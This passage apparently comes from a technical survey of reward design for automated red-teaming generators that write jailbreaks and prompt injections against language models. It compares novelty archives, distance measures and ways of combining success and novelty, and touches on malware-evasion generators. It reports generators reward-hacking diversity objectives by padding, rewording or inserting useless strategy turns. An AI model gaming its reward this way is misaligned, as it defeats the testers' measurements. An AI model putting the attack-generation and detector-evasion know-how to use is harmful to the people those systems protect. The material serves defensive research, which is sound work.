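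Switching to nearest neighbours gave the novelty term more influence. With the weight on success held at 0.4, Hong and colleagues' reward produced successful attacks 69 per cent of the time when it compared all neighbours and 48 per cent when it compared only 16. For the table, Zhao and colleagues matched the 16-neighbour result with a run at a weight of 0.3. A designer who changes the novelty rule therefore has to set the weights again.

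### The same driving failure 25 times

Stagnation is a problem for generators that already have a novelty term. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, show what a novelty term can add to a search without one. They applied adaptive stress testing, which rewards probable failures, to two simulated cars approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on either side. A failure occurred when the lead car came too close to a pedestrian or the car behind it.

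The search had to return 25 failures. In all 25, the lead car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it. The car could not have prevented this, so the other 24 examples added little to the first.

Corso and colleagues then changed the reward for reaching a failure from 0 to

(γ / m) × [sum of the distances between this failure's path and those of m earlier failures]

Here m is the number of failures found so far, up to 25, and γ sets the weight on difference. To compare two paths of unequal length, the team divided each into the same number of segments, found the centre of each segment, and averaged the distances between matching centres. The penalty for improbable disturbances stayed the same, so a larger γ allows a less probable failure to outscore a repeat if its path is different enough. For example, with γ at 10, a failure that repeats an earlier path and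 has a total penalty of 2 scores −2, while one with a penalty of 12 whose path differs by 3 metres on average scores +18.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With the distance term |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian walks too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

Both searches ran for the same number of iterations. The ten new failures suggest possible faults in how the cars drive that the original search missed. The paper reports only one set of 25 for each reward, so the exact split could change in another run, but finding two types of failure that the original search did not find at all is a substantial difference.

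The distance term didn't by itself make failures relevant, since the pedestrian was still at fault in 15 of the 25. Corso and colleagues addressed blame in a separate experiment, where they counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken a set of safe-driving rules for long enough. In most of the collisions this search found, the car broke the rules for more than a quarter of the time steps. They left combining the two changes to future work.

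### What to keep in the archive

The four designs store different things and compare each new candidate with different parts of the store.

| Work | What the archive holds | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman and Stanley | candidates that were unusually novel when found, and a few random ones | the 15 nearest, including the current population |
| Hong and colleagues | every attack in the run | all |
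| Zhao and colleagues | every attack in the run | the 16 nearest |
| Corso and colleagues | failures of the target | up to 25 |

An archive of every attack consists mainly of failed attacks when the target is strong. If Hong and colleagues' generator wrote its usual 40,000 attacks on Llama 2, the 196 successes made up 0.5 per cent of the archive. The novelty reward then mostly measured distance from attacks that hadn't worked. This helps a generator leave a hopeless region, but it also discourages it from staying near a promising one. An attack that almost succeeds soon has many failed variants around it, and they lower the reward for the variant that would have worked.

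Storing only successes avoids this, because the generator can try any number of variants and loses reward only for repeating a known success. But the archive is empty until the first success, so the novelty term offers no guidance when the success term is also least informative. Corso and colleagues' search could still learn at that stage because the original reward includes a term for how close the car came to the pedestrian.

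Measuring distance only within the current batch also encourages variety, but the generator can write the same varied batch after every update. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) compared novelty search with and without an archive, giving the version without one a larger population so that both used equal computation. The version without an archive did worse over five runs.

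An archive updated only between batches doesn't detect repeats within a batch. If the generator writes the same new attack 256 times in one batch, none of the copies is in the archive yet, so all 256 earn the full novelty reward. Comparing each attack with both the archive and the current population, as Lehman and Stanley do, covers repeats within a batch as well as repeats of earlier attacks.

The last choice is whether to remove old entries from the archive. Lehman and Stanley tried a rolling archive of 250 candidates, in which each addition replaced the oldest entry. Search with this archive solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, taking 38,324 attempts on average. Successful runs with a permanent archive averaged 35,109, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that removing old entries may do little harm because the current population may no longer be able to return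 to the old behaviours.

That reasoning is less reassuring for a language model, because a small change in its policy can return it to an old style of attack, and the KL penalty pulls it back towards its starting point. Once an attack leaves the archive, it counts as new again, so the generator could cycle through the same attacks. In experiments on simulated tasks, *BR-NS* (2021) found that archives of 6,000 entries reduced the potential for such cycling compared with archives of 2,000.

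The larger archive took almost four times as long to search, 0.042 milliseconds instead of 0.011. This extra time is probably minor in red-teaming. Zhao and colleagues' runs produced 512,000 attacks each, and comparing every embedding with all the earlier ones takes about 130 billion comparisons, which is a small amount of work for the hardware that runs the generator and the target. Memory limits are therefore a weak reason to remove earlier attacks from the archive.

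### A reward that changes during training

An attack's success score stays the same as long as the target and the judge do, but its novelty falls each time the generator writes something similar. The formula for the optimal policy in the previous section assumes a fixed reward, so with a novelty term it describes only the best policy for the current archive. As the generator moves towards that policy, it adds similar attacks to the archive, which lowers their novelty and changes the best policy, so training has no end point at which the generator can settle.

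Rewards from different stages of a run are therefore not comparable. The average reward may fall because the generator is getting worse, or because easily found new attacks are running out even as the success rate rises. Testers need to record success and novelty separately to tell which is happening.

The effect on learning depends on what the update compares each reward with. Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which subtracts a learned prediction of the reward instead of a group average. The prediction comes from earlier experience, so it lags behind the archive. When an attack the generator often produces loses its novelty, its reward falls below the prediction and the update makes it less likely. The lag adds error to the learning, but it helps push the generator away from repeats unless the software then subtracts the batch average from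 the advantages.

A group-relative advantage has no such lag, because all the attacks in a group are compared with the same archive. But if all sixteen attacks in a group are near copies, they all have the same low novelty, and the novelty term contributes nothing to their advantages. The update can favour a different attack only if the group contains one. A novelty term added after the generator has collapsed may therefore have little effect, so it makes sense to include the term from the start, perhaps with an entropy bonus to keep unusual attacks appearing.

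*Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* suggests, as a hypothesis, adding a selection pressure tied to the behaviour space itself rather than to an archive that keeps changing.

Because the reward changes during the run, the generator may abandon a successful kind of attack once new examples of it earn little for novelty. The final policy may therefore not be the best attacker, so testers should save the attacks as they appear. Zhao and colleagues similarly say that the main output of red-teaming is the data, not the policy.

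They and Hong et al. therefore measured variety across all the attacks from the run. This is a reasonable measure of the collection, but it can make the generator look more varied than it is. Suppose a generator writes one attack 10,000 times, then does the same with 49 others. Two attacks picked at random from the run will differ 98 per cent of the time, although the generator was repeating itself throughout. Tava's ADR would detect this repetition, because it compares attacks that the generator wrote at the same point in training.

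## What the distance measures: wording, subject or strategy

A novelty term rewards distance, whatever that distance measures. If the distance compares words, the generator can earn the reward by rewording an old attack, and if it mostly tracks subject matter, by using the same trick on a new subject. A better archive doesn't correct this, because the rules in the previous section only combine distances, regardless of what they measure.

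Besides word overlap and embedding distance, designers have used measures of topic and strategy. Topic measures compare what harm the attacks are about, and strategy measures compare how they get the target to fail, for example by framing a request as fiction or claiming authority. The table shows roughly how each measure responds when a generator changes an old attack.

| Change to the old attack | Word overlap | Embedding | Topic | Strategy |
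|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms throughout | Large | Small | None | None |
| Unrelated text in front | Moderate | Large | Small | None |
| Same strategy, new subject | Moderate | Large | Large | None |
| New strategy, same subject | Large | Moderate | None | Large |

The first two changes expose no new weakness. The third may expose one if the target refuses some subjects more reliably than others. Testers most often want the fourth.

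### Word overlap

One common measure lists every sequence of three consecutive words (3-gram) in each text and computes

distance = 1 − (sequences in both texts / distinct sequences in either)

A ten-word sentence has eight overlapping three-word sequences. Replacing one word in the middle changes three of them, so the old and new sentences share five of eleven distinct sequences and the distance between them is 0.55. Replacing the third, sixth and ninth words with synonyms changes all eight, so the distance is 1, the maximum, even though the meaning is the same.

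Tava's second study shows that 3-gram distance can reveal little about a real generator. The average 3-gram distance between attacks on the same goal was 0.95 after the first update and stayed within 4 per cent of that in all three runs. Over the same period, the average embedding distance fell by about half, from 0.211 to 0.109 with co-training and to 0.108 with a frozen target. With half the learning rate, it fell to 0.151.

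The distance barely changed even when a common opening spread among the attacks. An attack of 50 words has 48 three-word sequences, and a shared four-word opening accounts for only two of them. Two such attacks with nothing else in common have 94 distinct sequences between them, so their distance is 1 − 2/94 = 0.98.

A distance measure that starts at 95 per cent of its maximum also leaves little room to reward further increases in distance. Word overlap is still useful for catching near-exact copies.

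### Embedding distance

Embeddings are meant to capture meaning, not wording, but most of an attack's meaning may be its subject. In CoFiBreak (October 2026), Song and colleagues measured how much the subject contributes. They had a language model write attacks for 50 harmful goals using strategies from two published lists, Déjà Vu and PAP, and compared pairs of attacks with two embedding models. The table gives the average cosine similarity.

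| Strategy list | Embedding model | Same goal, same strategy | Same goal, different strategy | Different goal, same strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

In the first row, changing only the strategy lowers the similarity by 0.068, while changing only the goal lowers it by 0.370, more than five times as much. In the other rows, the effect of the goal is 2.3 to 3.2 times that of the strategy.

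In the first column, two attacks with the same goal and strategy have a similarity of only 0.717, so the model's different wording alone puts them 0.283 apart. Changing the strategy raises the distance to 0.351. This matters for a reward because a generator can reword an old attack and get about four-fifths of the distance it would get from a new strategy, with much less risk that the attack stops working.

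The subject doesn't always dominate this much. In Tava's runs, the untrained generator's attacks were 0.211 apart on the same goal and 0.232 apart on different goals, a difference of only 0.021. That study used a different embedding model and a generator that chose its own strategies, and either could explain the contrast. Designers should make this comparison on their own attacks before deciding what an embedding distance rewards.

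Generators do find ways to increase distance without changing strategy. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) describes RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection generator that succeeded against GPT-4o 98 per cent of the time, and reports that such generators tend to "reward-hack" diversity objectives. According to *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), RL-Hammer's designers tried rewarding embedding distance and low word overlap, but the generator earned these rewards by changing letter case and wording, or by putting irrelevant text in front of the attack, while keeping the same strategy.

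Irrelevant text can increase the distance between two attacks because an embedding represents the whole input. Suppose, as a simplification, that a text's embedding is the average of the embeddings of its parts. Two copies of one attack are at distance 0. If each copy gets a different, unrelated passage with the same weight as the attack, the two are 0.5 apart.

Longer attacks can also look more alike. Suppose each sentence's embedding combines a component common to all attacks on the goal with an equally large component of its own, unrelated to any other sentence's. When the text's embedding is the average over n sentences, the sentences' own components partly cancel out, and the distance between two attacks is

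1 / (n + 1)

Doubling the length from two sentences to four lowers the distance from 0.33 to 0.20, although the sentences are as varied as before. Real embedding models are more complicated, but this effect may explain why the fall in variety in Tava's runs was smaller after matching for length. An embedding distance can therefore be wrong in either direction when length changes, because unrelated padding raises it and more text on the same subject lowers it.

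A rise in the score may also be too small to matter. When Beutel and colleagues tested Hong and colleagues' curiosity reward on jailbreaks, attacks were on average 0.08 apart, compared with 0.02 for a generator rewarded only for success. The attacks still looked "fairly uniform to the human eye".

### Topic-level distance

If the generator chooses its own subjects, testers may want to reward it for covering many kinds of harm. *ROSE* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that word and sentence measures capture this variety poorly. It takes its topic embedding from Llama Guard, a safety classifier that sorts exchanges into categories of harm. The classifier reads the attack together with the target's reply, and the embedding is its last internal state before it gives a verdict. The topic score is the average cosine distance to the nearest earlier exchanges.

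One example comes from CALM, a generator with an exploration bonus, which had converged on requests for medical advice. Two of these requests scored 0.80 and 0.70 for variety of wording, and 0.87 and 0.79 for sentence-level variety, which uses an ordinary embedding. An attack about a non-violent crime scored only a little higher, with 0.89 for wording and 0.95 at the sentence level, but its topic score was 0.56, compared with 0.03 for the medical requests.

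This seems to contradict CoFiBreak's finding that embeddings respond strongly to the goal. The likely explanation is that "subject" has several levels. An ordinary embedding places requests about two different medicines far apart, so distances are already large within medical advice, and moving to another category of harm adds little. A classifier trained to recognise categories is largely unaffected by such details.

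Ding and colleagues then compared 10,240 attacks from each of several generators with three existing collections of jailbreaks, using GPT-4o as the target.

| Source of attacks | ASR | Wording | Sentence | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with a success reward only | 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Hong and colleagues' generator | 86% | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Zhao and colleagues' generator | 83% | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
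| CALM | 87% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Existing collections | 3–39% | 0.00–0.09 | 0.23–0.41 | 0.10–0.24 |

Hong and colleagues reward variety of wording and embedding distance, and both are much higher than with a success reward. Topic variety, which they don't reward, is almost the same. The attacks in existing collections reuse templates, so their wording score is near zero, but they cover more kinds of harm than those from any of the generators.

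ROSE adds the topic score to its reward. Across seven targets, its success-weighted topic variety averaged 4.0 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for the best alternative. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the topic score, because ROSE also gave its generator varied everyday prompts to build on, and the evaluation used the same topic measure as the reward.

A generator could also exploit a topic reward by applying one attack template to every category of harm, because the classifier's categories describe the harm and not the method.

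Assigning goals to the generator is another way to vary the subjects, but it works only if an attack must achieve its assigned goal to count as a success. In Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, half of the success score came from a judge for the specific goal and half from a general moderation service. The generators learned mainly to elicit replies that the moderation service flagged, which made their attacks less varied than the list of goals. The service flagged the replies to 79 to 89 per cent of the attacks, but only 3 to 15 per cent of the attacks achieved the assigned goal.

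### Removing the goal from the embedding

When the testers supply the goals, the novelty term no longer needs to reward differences in subject. Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks with quite different goals often followed the same pattern, such as a request for a satirical opinion piece, so they removed the goal from each attack's embedding before measuring distance.

The method treats the goals as directions in the embedding space. The team embeds the seed example for each goal in a batch and uses QR decomposition, a standard procedure in linear algebra, to find perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix Q, then for any attack embedding x,

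part explained by the goals = QQᵀx

remainder = x − QQᵀx

The novelty reward is one minus the highest cosine similarity between the new attack's remainder and that of any earlier attack in the same sequence.

A hypothetical embedding of four numbers illustrates the effect. The first two represent goals A and B, and the last two represent strategies 1 and 2.

- Goal A with strategy 1: (3, 0, 1, 0)
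- Goal A with strategy 2: (3, 0, 0, 1)
- Goal B with strategy 1: (0, 3, 1, 0)

Removing the goals sets the first two numbers to zero, which reverses the comparison:

| Pair | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal, different strategy | 0.9 | 0 |
| Different goal, same strategy | 0.1 | 1 |

Beutel and colleagues compared three rewards on two tasks. "Style distance" in the table is the distance after removing the goals, and every figure is an average over three training runs.

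| Task | Distance rewarded | Overall distance | Style distance | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | none | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Jailbreaks | overall | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Jailbreaks | style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |
| Prompt injection | none | 0.21 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Prompt injection | overall | 0.20 | 0.50 | 42% |
| Prompt injection | style | 0.20 | 0.62 | 35% |

The generator rewarded for style distance achieved the highest style distance on both tasks. On prompt injection, rewarding overall distance increased neither measure. The spread in style distance across runs was as high as 0.15, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

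Song and colleagues use a related method called LEACE, which works from attacks labelled by goal rather than from embeddings of the goals themselves. It finds the directions in which the average attack embedding differs between goals and removes them, changing the embeddings as little as possible otherwise. A linear model can then no longer predict an attack's goal from its embedding.

This changes how existing generators compare. The next table gives the average distance between attacks across all the goals in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. The measure is cosine distance divided by two, so it runs from 0 to 1. ADV-LLM, SEMA and TROJail are earlier trained generators, and Crescendo prompts a large model to escalate a conversation step by step.

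| Generator | Goals left in | Goals removed |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.305 | 0.004 |
| SEMA | 0.338 | 0.174 |
| TROJail | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Crescendo | 0.408 | 0.259 |
| CoFiBreak | 0.372 | 0.363 |

Nearly all of ADV-LLM's apparent variety came from the list of goals. On HarmBench the effect was less extreme, with 0.089 remaining after the goals were removed. CoFiBreak moves from joint fifth of the ten generators tested to first, but this measure suits it because its reward also increases with distance measured without the goals.

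A better test is to train without removing the goal and evaluate with the goals left in. On 30 goals with five attacks each, training this way lowered the average distance between attacks on the same goal from 0.259 to 0.220. Success rose from 67 to 71 per cent, which means six more attacks succeeded. Removing the goal during training therefore seems to increase variety even by the ordinary measure, though the comparison is small.

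Song and colleagues note that the method removes only linear information, so traces of the goal may remain. It can also remove too much. If a generator always uses fiction for violent goals and claimed authority for financial ones, the projection deletes the difference between the two strategies along with the difference between the goals. Each goal can also use up one dimension of the embedding, so a small embedding and a long list of goals could leave almost nothing to measure. CoFiBreak has plenty of dimensions left, because its embeddings have 3,072 and the first fit used 104 goals.

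The directions also drift as the generator changes, so Song and colleagues refit them every 20 updates. Embeddings stored under the old projection are not comparable with new ones, so they empty the archive each time, which lets the generator return to old attacks. Storing the original embeddings and projecting them again after each refit would avoid the problem.

### Strategy labels

A more direct approach is to have a judge name the strategies. CoFiBreak's judge labels each turn of a conversation with any of seven strategies, and the reward favours those that other successful attacks in the group neglect. If p_k is the share of strategy k in one attack and q_k is its average share in the group,

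strategy reward = −Σ p_k log q_k − 0.3 × (−Σ p_k log p_k)

The first part is large when an attack uses rare strategies. The second is a small charge for mixing several strategies in one attack.

Suppose strategy A makes up 90 per cent of the group's labels and strategy B 10 per cent. An attack that uses only A earns 0.11, and one that uses only B earns 2.30. A five-turn attack that uses A four times and B once earns 0.39, more than three times as much as A alone.

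The last case is a weakness of the measure. Song and colleagues want the generator to be able to add a neglected strategy in one turn without replacing the strategy that already works. But the success score depends on the final reply and doesn't show which turn was responsible. A generator can therefore rely on strategy A every time, insert a turn of strategy B that contributes nothing, and collect extra reward. The judge has to quote at least 15 characters from the turn as evidence for each label, which guards against invented labels but not against unnecessary turns.

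Labels also don't measure repetition within a strategy. In one of Tava's earlier runs, the mix of attack families became more even during training. A concentration index, the sum of the squared family shares, fell from 0.400 to 0.277, where 1 means a single family and 0.143 means an even split among seven. Over the same period, the average distance between attacks of the same family on the same goal fell from 0.208 to 0.130. A reward based on family labels would have risen even though the attacks within each family grew more alike.

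CoFiBreak therefore combines the labels with embedding distance. When Song and colleagues removed the embedding terms, the average distance between attacks on the same goal fell from 0.259 to 0.177. When they replaced embedding distance with word overlap, variety stayed nearly the same (0.253 or 0.260, depending on the version), but success fell from 67 per cent to 51 or 61 per cent. Word overlap may thus be less misleading when another term already rewards different strategies.

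### A dictionary that grows with the attacks

A reward based on a fixed list of strategies gives no credit for a strategy missing from the list. He et al. instead build the list during training. After each successful prompt injection, a language model writes a short explanation of how the text diverted the target from its user's task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system then embeds the explanation instead of the attack, so rewording the attack should have little effect on the measured distance.

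Thousands of these explanations overlap, so the system condenses them by sparse dictionary learning. With the explanations' embeddings as the columns of a matrix X, it looks for a smaller set of strategies D and a table of weights Γ that minimise

½ × ‖X − DΓ‖² + α × (sum of the absolute weights in Γ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding each explanation from the strategies in the dictionary. The second pushes most weights to zero, so each explanation uses only a few strategies.

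For a new attack, the system finds the dictionary strategies that best rebuild its explanation, and a language model grades how completely they account for the attack. The grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score, and the reward is

coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability)

An attack that fails earns nothing from this term, and neither does a success that known strategies fully explain.

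The dictionary has to keep changing. If it stayed fixed, the generator could find one strategy outside it and repeat that strategy for the rest of the run. Rebuilding it only from recent attacks would let the generator cycle back to old strategies, as an archive that drops old entries does. He and colleagues rebuild it at regular intervals, keeping the old explanations and adding new ones that the current dictionary explains poorly.

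This reward shares a loophole with CoFiBreak's labels. When an attack combines several strategies, its explainability score is their average. If an attack succeeds only because of a familiar strategy (explainability 1) but also includes an unfamiliar one that has no effect (explainability 0), it scores 0.5 and earns half the maximum reward. He and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

He and colleagues also used the score to test two existing generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They built dictionaries from each generator's successful attacks at nine points in training and checked how well these explained ChatInject, a set of prompt injections that neither generator had produced. The score should rise if a generator keeps finding strategies that matter elsewhere. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 against the target model Qwen3-4B and 0.35 against Llama-8B, while PISmith's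 stagnated or fell. The generator trained with the coverage reward reached about 0.60 and 0.77 against the same targets. They conclude that the older generators had satisfied their diversity terms by varying the wording of a few strategies.

The fall in PISmith's score is a reason to treat the score with caution. A growing collection can't lose strategies, so the score must partly reflect how the dictionary is built. The team suggests that repeated strategies may crowd out the rest. The score also resembles the new generator's own reward.

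A more independent test is whether the attacks help to harden a target. He and colleagues trained both targets on each generator's attacks, once by reinforcement learning (RL) and once by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which copies the target's correct actions. They then ran three kinds of unseen attack on 40 new tasks. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best, so lower is better.

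| Source of training attacks | Qwen3-4B, RL | Qwen3-4B, SFT | Llama-8B, RL | Llama-8B, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Coverage reward | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith had broken Qwen3-4B on 69 per cent of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on only 33 per cent, yet PISmith's attacks gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four columns. Two of those three differences are only one or two tasks out of 40, so the main evidence is the large gap in the first column. The coverage reward did best in every column. Its generator also produced the largest number of successful attacks, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B compared with PISmith's 7,132, so variety may not account for the whole advantage. But PISmith's results show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a more robust target.

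### Counting strategies at equal numbers of successes

Counting the distinct strategies among successful attacks, which seems simpler than measuring any distance, can favor a generator with more successes because it has more chances to include rare strategies. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. They use rarefaction, which estimates how many species each sample would contain if all the samples were the same size.

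Suppose generator A has 1,000 successes, of which 910 use one strategy and ten use each of nine others. Generator B has 100 successes, spread evenly over eight strategies. A has the higher raw count of strategies, ten to B's eight. In a random sample of 100 of A's successes, however, each of the nine rare strategies has a 65 per cent chance of appearing, so the expected number of strategies is 1 + 9 × 0.65 = 6.9, fewer than B's eight.

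Song and colleagues put each generator's successful attacks in random order 80 times and averaged the number of distinct strategies found after each attack. They used a dictionary of 397 strategies, separate from the seven labels in CoFiBreak's reward. SEMA's reward depends only on success. At equal numbers of successes, CoFiBreak had used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

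The most effective strategies also differed between targets. Fictional framing was the most common strategy in successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, while drawing out instructions step by step was the most common against the other two. A generator limited to one of these strategies would have given a misleading picture of at least one target.

Part of CoFiBreak's lead could come from how the team counted strategies. Its conversations contained more strategies on average than SEMA's, but only 15 per cent more (3.07 against 2.67). In addition, rarefaction equalises the number of successes but not the number of goals they cover, and some dictionary entries, such as asking where to obtain illegal goods, describe a subject as much as a strategy. A generator that succeeds on more goals could therefore collect more labels. This may have helped CoFiBreak against Claude Opus 4.6, where it succeeded on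 53 per cent of goals within ten attempts and SEMA on 25 per cent. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, the two succeeded on 90 and 87 per cent, and the gap in strategies was the widest of the three.

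## Combining success, novelty and size in one reward

Each attack gets a single reward, so a designer has to decide how the scores for success, novelty and size combine. Even when the scores are accurate, different rules favour different attacks. Consider four attacks, with every score on a scale from 0 to 1 and success read as the chance that the attack works:

| Attack | Success | Novelty | Size | Description |
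|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | near copy of a known success |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | fairly new, works almost half the time |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | original, but nearly always fails |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | new and effective, but a very large change |

A tester could have a reason to want any of them, because none is at least as good as another on all three scores.

### Adding the terms

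The weighted sum, w_s × success + w_n × novelty − w_p × size, gives these rewards:

| Weights (w_s, w_n, w_p) | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.75 | A |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.10 | D |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | A and C |

With the first set of weights, the generator learns to repeat what already works. Doubling the novelty weight gives D the highest reward, although its change is eight times as large as A's. If the size weight is also doubled, A, which almost always succeeds, earns the same reward as C, which fails nine times in ten.

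B never comes first, and no choice of weights can change that as long as success and novelty both have positive weights. To prove this, compare B with the average of A and C. Their average scores are 0.5 for success, 0.5 for novelty and 0.1 for size, so the average of their rewards is

0.5 × w_s + 0.5 × w_n − 0.1 × w_p

B's reward is 0.45 × w_s + 0.45 × w_n − 0.1 × w_p, which is 0.05 × (w_s + w_n) lower than the average of A's and C's rewards. At least one of A and C must have a reward at or above that average, and therefore higher than B's.

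The average of A and C looks better than B only because A supplies the success and C supplies the novelty. A hundred attacks like A and a hundred like C would produce 100 successes, but 90 of them would be near copies of old attacks. Two hundred attacks like B would produce 90 successes, all of them fairly new. A search that keeps the whole Pareto front would keep B, but training a generator on a weighted sum would not favor it.

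### A weighted sum for malware

In malware research, *AIMED-RL* (Castro et al., 2021) used a reward with several added terms. Early malware generators tended to apply long sequences of similar changes to a file, according to *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), so *AIMED-RL* included a penalty meant to make the changes more varied. Its generator was a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN), the algorithm that had settled on a single kind of change in the MERLIN experiments.

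*REPLICANT* (2026), which reimplements the attack for comparison, lists four parts of the reward:

- a bonus of 10 for evasion
- a term based on the number of changes applied
- a term based on how similar the file remains to the original
- a penalty for repeating a kind of change

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Adversarial Sample Generation for PE Malware* (2025) gives the weights as 0.5 for detection, 0.3 for the number of changes and 0.2 for similarity. It also reports that Castro et al. found the best trade-off when about 40 per cent of the file had changed, which was enough to evade the classifier without breaking the program. The best size of change in this design is therefore moderate rather than minimal.

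The repeat penalty seems to have helped the generator both succeed and vary its changes. In *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection*, Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues (2023) report that generators trained with the penalty had higher best and average evasion rates than those trained without it. Castro et al. describe their results as competitive with those of earlier trained generators, with shorter sequences of changes. The penalty probably helps because many changes do little the second time, so a repeat wastes one of a limited number of steps.

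However, this penalty covers a much narrower kind of variety than an archive does, because it compares the changes within one sequence rather than comparing attacks with each other. A generator could apply the same three changes to every file without being penalized, as long as the three differ from each other.

### When one term drowns the others

How much each term contributes to AIMED-RL's reward depends on its scale as well as its weight. The weights are 0.5 for detection, 0.3 for the number of changes and 0.2 for similarity. If evasion is worth 10 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1, detection contributes up to 5 of a maximum reward of 5.5, or 91 per cent. It would make up half of the maximum only if all three terms had the same range.

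*REPLICANT* describes a more extreme example in another malware generator, MEME. MEME's reward is 10 for evasion and, at every other step, the drop in a stand-in classifier's score. That score can drop by at most 1 in total, so the reward for evasion is at least ten times the combined reward for partial progress. The small scale suits partial progress, as it did in MERLIN, but a novelty term on the same scale would hardly affect which successful attacks the generator learned to produce.

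Within a group of attacks, a term's influence on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation. Two terms with equal weights and the same 0 to 1 range can therefore differ in influence. For example, a success flag is either 0 or 1, while embedding distances between attacks on one goal may all lie close to 0.2.

Suppose the four attacks have the same novelty as before, but the measure records it at a tenth of the size: 0.01, 0.045, 0.09 and 0.07. With weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, A now comes first instead of D, because novelty can add at most 0.09 to any reward. The remedy is to normalise each term before adding it:

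normalised score = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

| How novelty enters the sum | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| One tenth of the original scale | 0.86 | 0.445 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Either scale, after normalising all three terms | −0.10 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

D is first again, and the units no longer affect the ranking. B still can't come first, because normalising only changes the weights of the sum and adds a constant.

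A group-relative advantage also divides by a standard deviation, but only after adding the terms. That standard deviation comes mostly from the largest term, and dividing every reward by it leaves the small term just as small relative to the others.

Normalising creates problems too, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies noise, as it does with a judge's grades. Beutel and colleagues normalise novelty over each batch and add 0.1 to the standard deviation to limit this.

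A second problem is that normalising removes the absolute level. The average is zero whether the attacks in a batch are near copies or highly varied, so the term doesn't penalise a collapse that affects all the attacks equally. Using a running mean and standard deviation from earlier batches would preserve some of that information.

### Multiplying the terms

A product makes each term depend on the others:

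reward = success × novelty × (1 − size)

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.081 | 0.182 | 0.081 | 0.112 |

With the product, B comes first by a wide margin. If success is a yes/no flag, an attack that works earns its novelty score, reduced for size, and an attack that fails earns nothing. The average reward therefore measures the yield of new weaknesses per attempt. A sum gives C nearly full credit for novelty even in the nine out of ten attempts that expose no weakness.

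In a product, multiplying one term by a constant scales every reward by the same factor. The ranking stays the same, so a term can't dominate the others just because of its units. Ordinary weights don't change the ranking either, so a designer who wants success to count for more has to raise it to a power. Squaring success puts D (0.090) ahead of B (0.082).

The drawback of multiplying the scores is that one score near zero brings the whole reward near zero. In a group where all the attacks fail, every attack gets a reward of zero and the generator learns nothing. Adding the scores still gives the more novel failures a higher reward, which may lead the generator to a weakness or only teach it to write unusual attacks that fail.

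### The product reward in practice

Beutel and colleagues train their generator on the product

reward = success × closeness to the seed × novelty × length factor

They say multiplying the terms was the most effective way to stop the generator from dropping one of the aims. Their published ablations remove individual terms but don't compare the product with a sum, so the evidence for this is their experience building the system.

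The team's average of goal and moderation scores led the jailbreak generator largely to ignore its goals. In an average, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other. An attack that scores 0.9 on moderation and 0.05 on the goal averages 0.475, almost as much as one that scores 0.5 on both. Multiplying the scores would have given 0.045 for the first attack and 0.25 for the second. The team notes in a footnote that multiplying would change how the generator learns. It might not have worked, because the untrained generator succeeded only about 1 per cent of the time even on moderation alone, and a product of two such rare successes would have provided very little signal.

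The generator writes a sequence of attacks for each goal, five in training and ten in testing, and receives feedback on whether the earlier ones worked. The reward counts closeness to the seed only for the first attack and novelty only for later ones. It uses a constant for any term that doesn't apply.

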